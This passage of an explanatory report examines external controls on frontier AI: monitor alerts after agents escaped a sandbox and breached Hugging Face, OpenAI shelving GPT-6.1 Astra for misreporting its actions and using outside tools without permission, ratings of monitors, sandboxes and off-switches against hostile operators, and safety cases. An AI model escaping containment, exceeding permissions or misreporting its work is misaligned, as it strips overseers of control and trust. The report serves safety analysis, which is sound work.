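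OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July, the replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, which concerned a new escape. But even 15 minutes is long enough for a harmless query to a chatbot to get through, and a harmful message would get through too.

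### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

If external controls were enough, a developer could release a badly behaved model as long as the controls around it were good. OpenAI could have done this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September but decided against it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

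Both faults weaken external controls that involve the user, who can't correct an action that is hidden or approve one that is never disclosed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users, so the company may also have had commercial reasons. Even so, it treated the model's own conduct as a condition for release.

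OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company has held back. OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that Hugging Face showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. During training, when a model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, when the model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. This division is sensible because a sandbox strict enough for training would make most products useless.

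### Controls in the hands of a hostile operator

All of these controls assume that whoever runs the model wants them to work. Ansari tested that assumption for twenty mechanisms that operate while a model is in use. He rated each mechanism against adversaries in four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner) at three levels of capability, giving twelve ratings per mechanism. The table shows how many of the twelve fell into each category for seven of the mechanisms.

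| Mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filtering | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reading the model's reasoning | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Permission checks on actions | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sandboxes for tools | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Off-switch | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Signed records of tool calls | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Hardware that attests what it runs | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Across all twenty mechanisms, 154 of the 240 ratings concern an adversary to whom the mechanism applies. Ansari rates the mechanism adequate in 38 of these, about a quarter, even though 15 of the twenty rest on technology that is already in commercial use. That technology is ready only for a cooperative deployer and for users of low to medium capability. (The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the scores for technical readiness and agreed exactly on five.)

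Account limits and sandboxes that the hosting company runs can still work after fine-tuning if the model stays on the company's servers. But they don't protect against a deployer who controls the platform and can switch them off. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state in that role. Attestation could help outsiders here, because the hardware produces cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. Ansari considers it two to three years away for this purpose, mainly because providers haven't built it into their AI services.

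### What a safety case adds

A developer who combines training, containment and monitoring needs a way to decide whether the combination is good enough. Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

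OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. A safety case for one training run might claim that the run won't damage anyone else's systems, and support the claim in four steps:

1. The model rarely tries to leave its environment. The evidence would come from alignment tests, along with checks on whether the model recognises them as tests.
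2. The sandbox stops it when it does try. The evidence would come from attempts to break the sandbox with capable models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models do this continuously.
3. If the sandbox fails, people notice in time. The evidence would be how quickly alerts arrive and how quickly someone can pause the run, compared with how quickly the model could do damage.
4. The first three safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

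In the replay of the July incident, the third step has a margin of about 30 hours. A model that could do the same damage in ten minutes would leave no margin, even with the same monitor. The safety case would no longer hold, and the developer would have to revise it before training such a model. A safety case is more useful than a list of safeguards because it includes what each safeguard has to achieve, so developers can tell when a change in the model has made one inadequate.

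According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning up training data so that cheating doesn't earn rewards, and blocking a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set threshold. They also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and using a live alert system that pages someone and automatically pauses the run. The guidelines don't cover use inside the company or after release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

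Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would improve the four-step argument, because an escape attempt that the sandbox blocks supports the second step but counts against the first. A developer who records only successful escapes loses that information.

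### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some external control a legal duty. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical and recruitment tools, will have to design them so that people can oversee and stop them, and keep monitoring them after release. Organisations that use these systems will have to monitor them too. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

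Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari objects that this threshold ignores the capability a model gains from tools and longer reasoning when people use it.

The incidents of 2026 revealed a different gap, because they all happened during tests or training. The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. According to a legal analysis Ansari cites, the Act does cover AI systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but he adds that nobody has worked out what this requires in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document, covers models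 the company has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight.

### What the controls cost

The most visible drawback of external control is delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and put off its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also stopped a significant number of other tests and training runs until it could move them to more secure systems. Safety research depends on the same systems, so a pause can delay the research that would make pauses unnecessary, and OpenAI moved that research first. Monitoring also takes computing power, and after the July incident OpenAI began using significantly more of it to monitor its models' reasoning. A large company can absorb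 that cost more easily than a small competitor.

Controls also make systems less useful. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, although many users want a model that works well on live websites. When the company restored employees' access to its long-running model, the new monitor could pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

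Monitoring a model after release also means recording what people ask it. Ansari notes that this affects privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its logs for 90. Approved OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to keep nothing, which a hospital may well prefer for its patients' questions. But OpenAI then can't search weeks of queries for patterns of misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such searches one of the best defences against misuse.

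Finally, the controls give power to whoever operates them. A provider that can identify every customer, limit what each may do and suspend a running system can stop a criminal, but can also cut off a hospital over a billing dispute or at a government's demand. The hospital can avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it must then build and maintain the controls itself. Similar concerns arise inside AI companies. OpenAI's guidelines would have the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve a training run. Mowshowitz would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with a single level of management.
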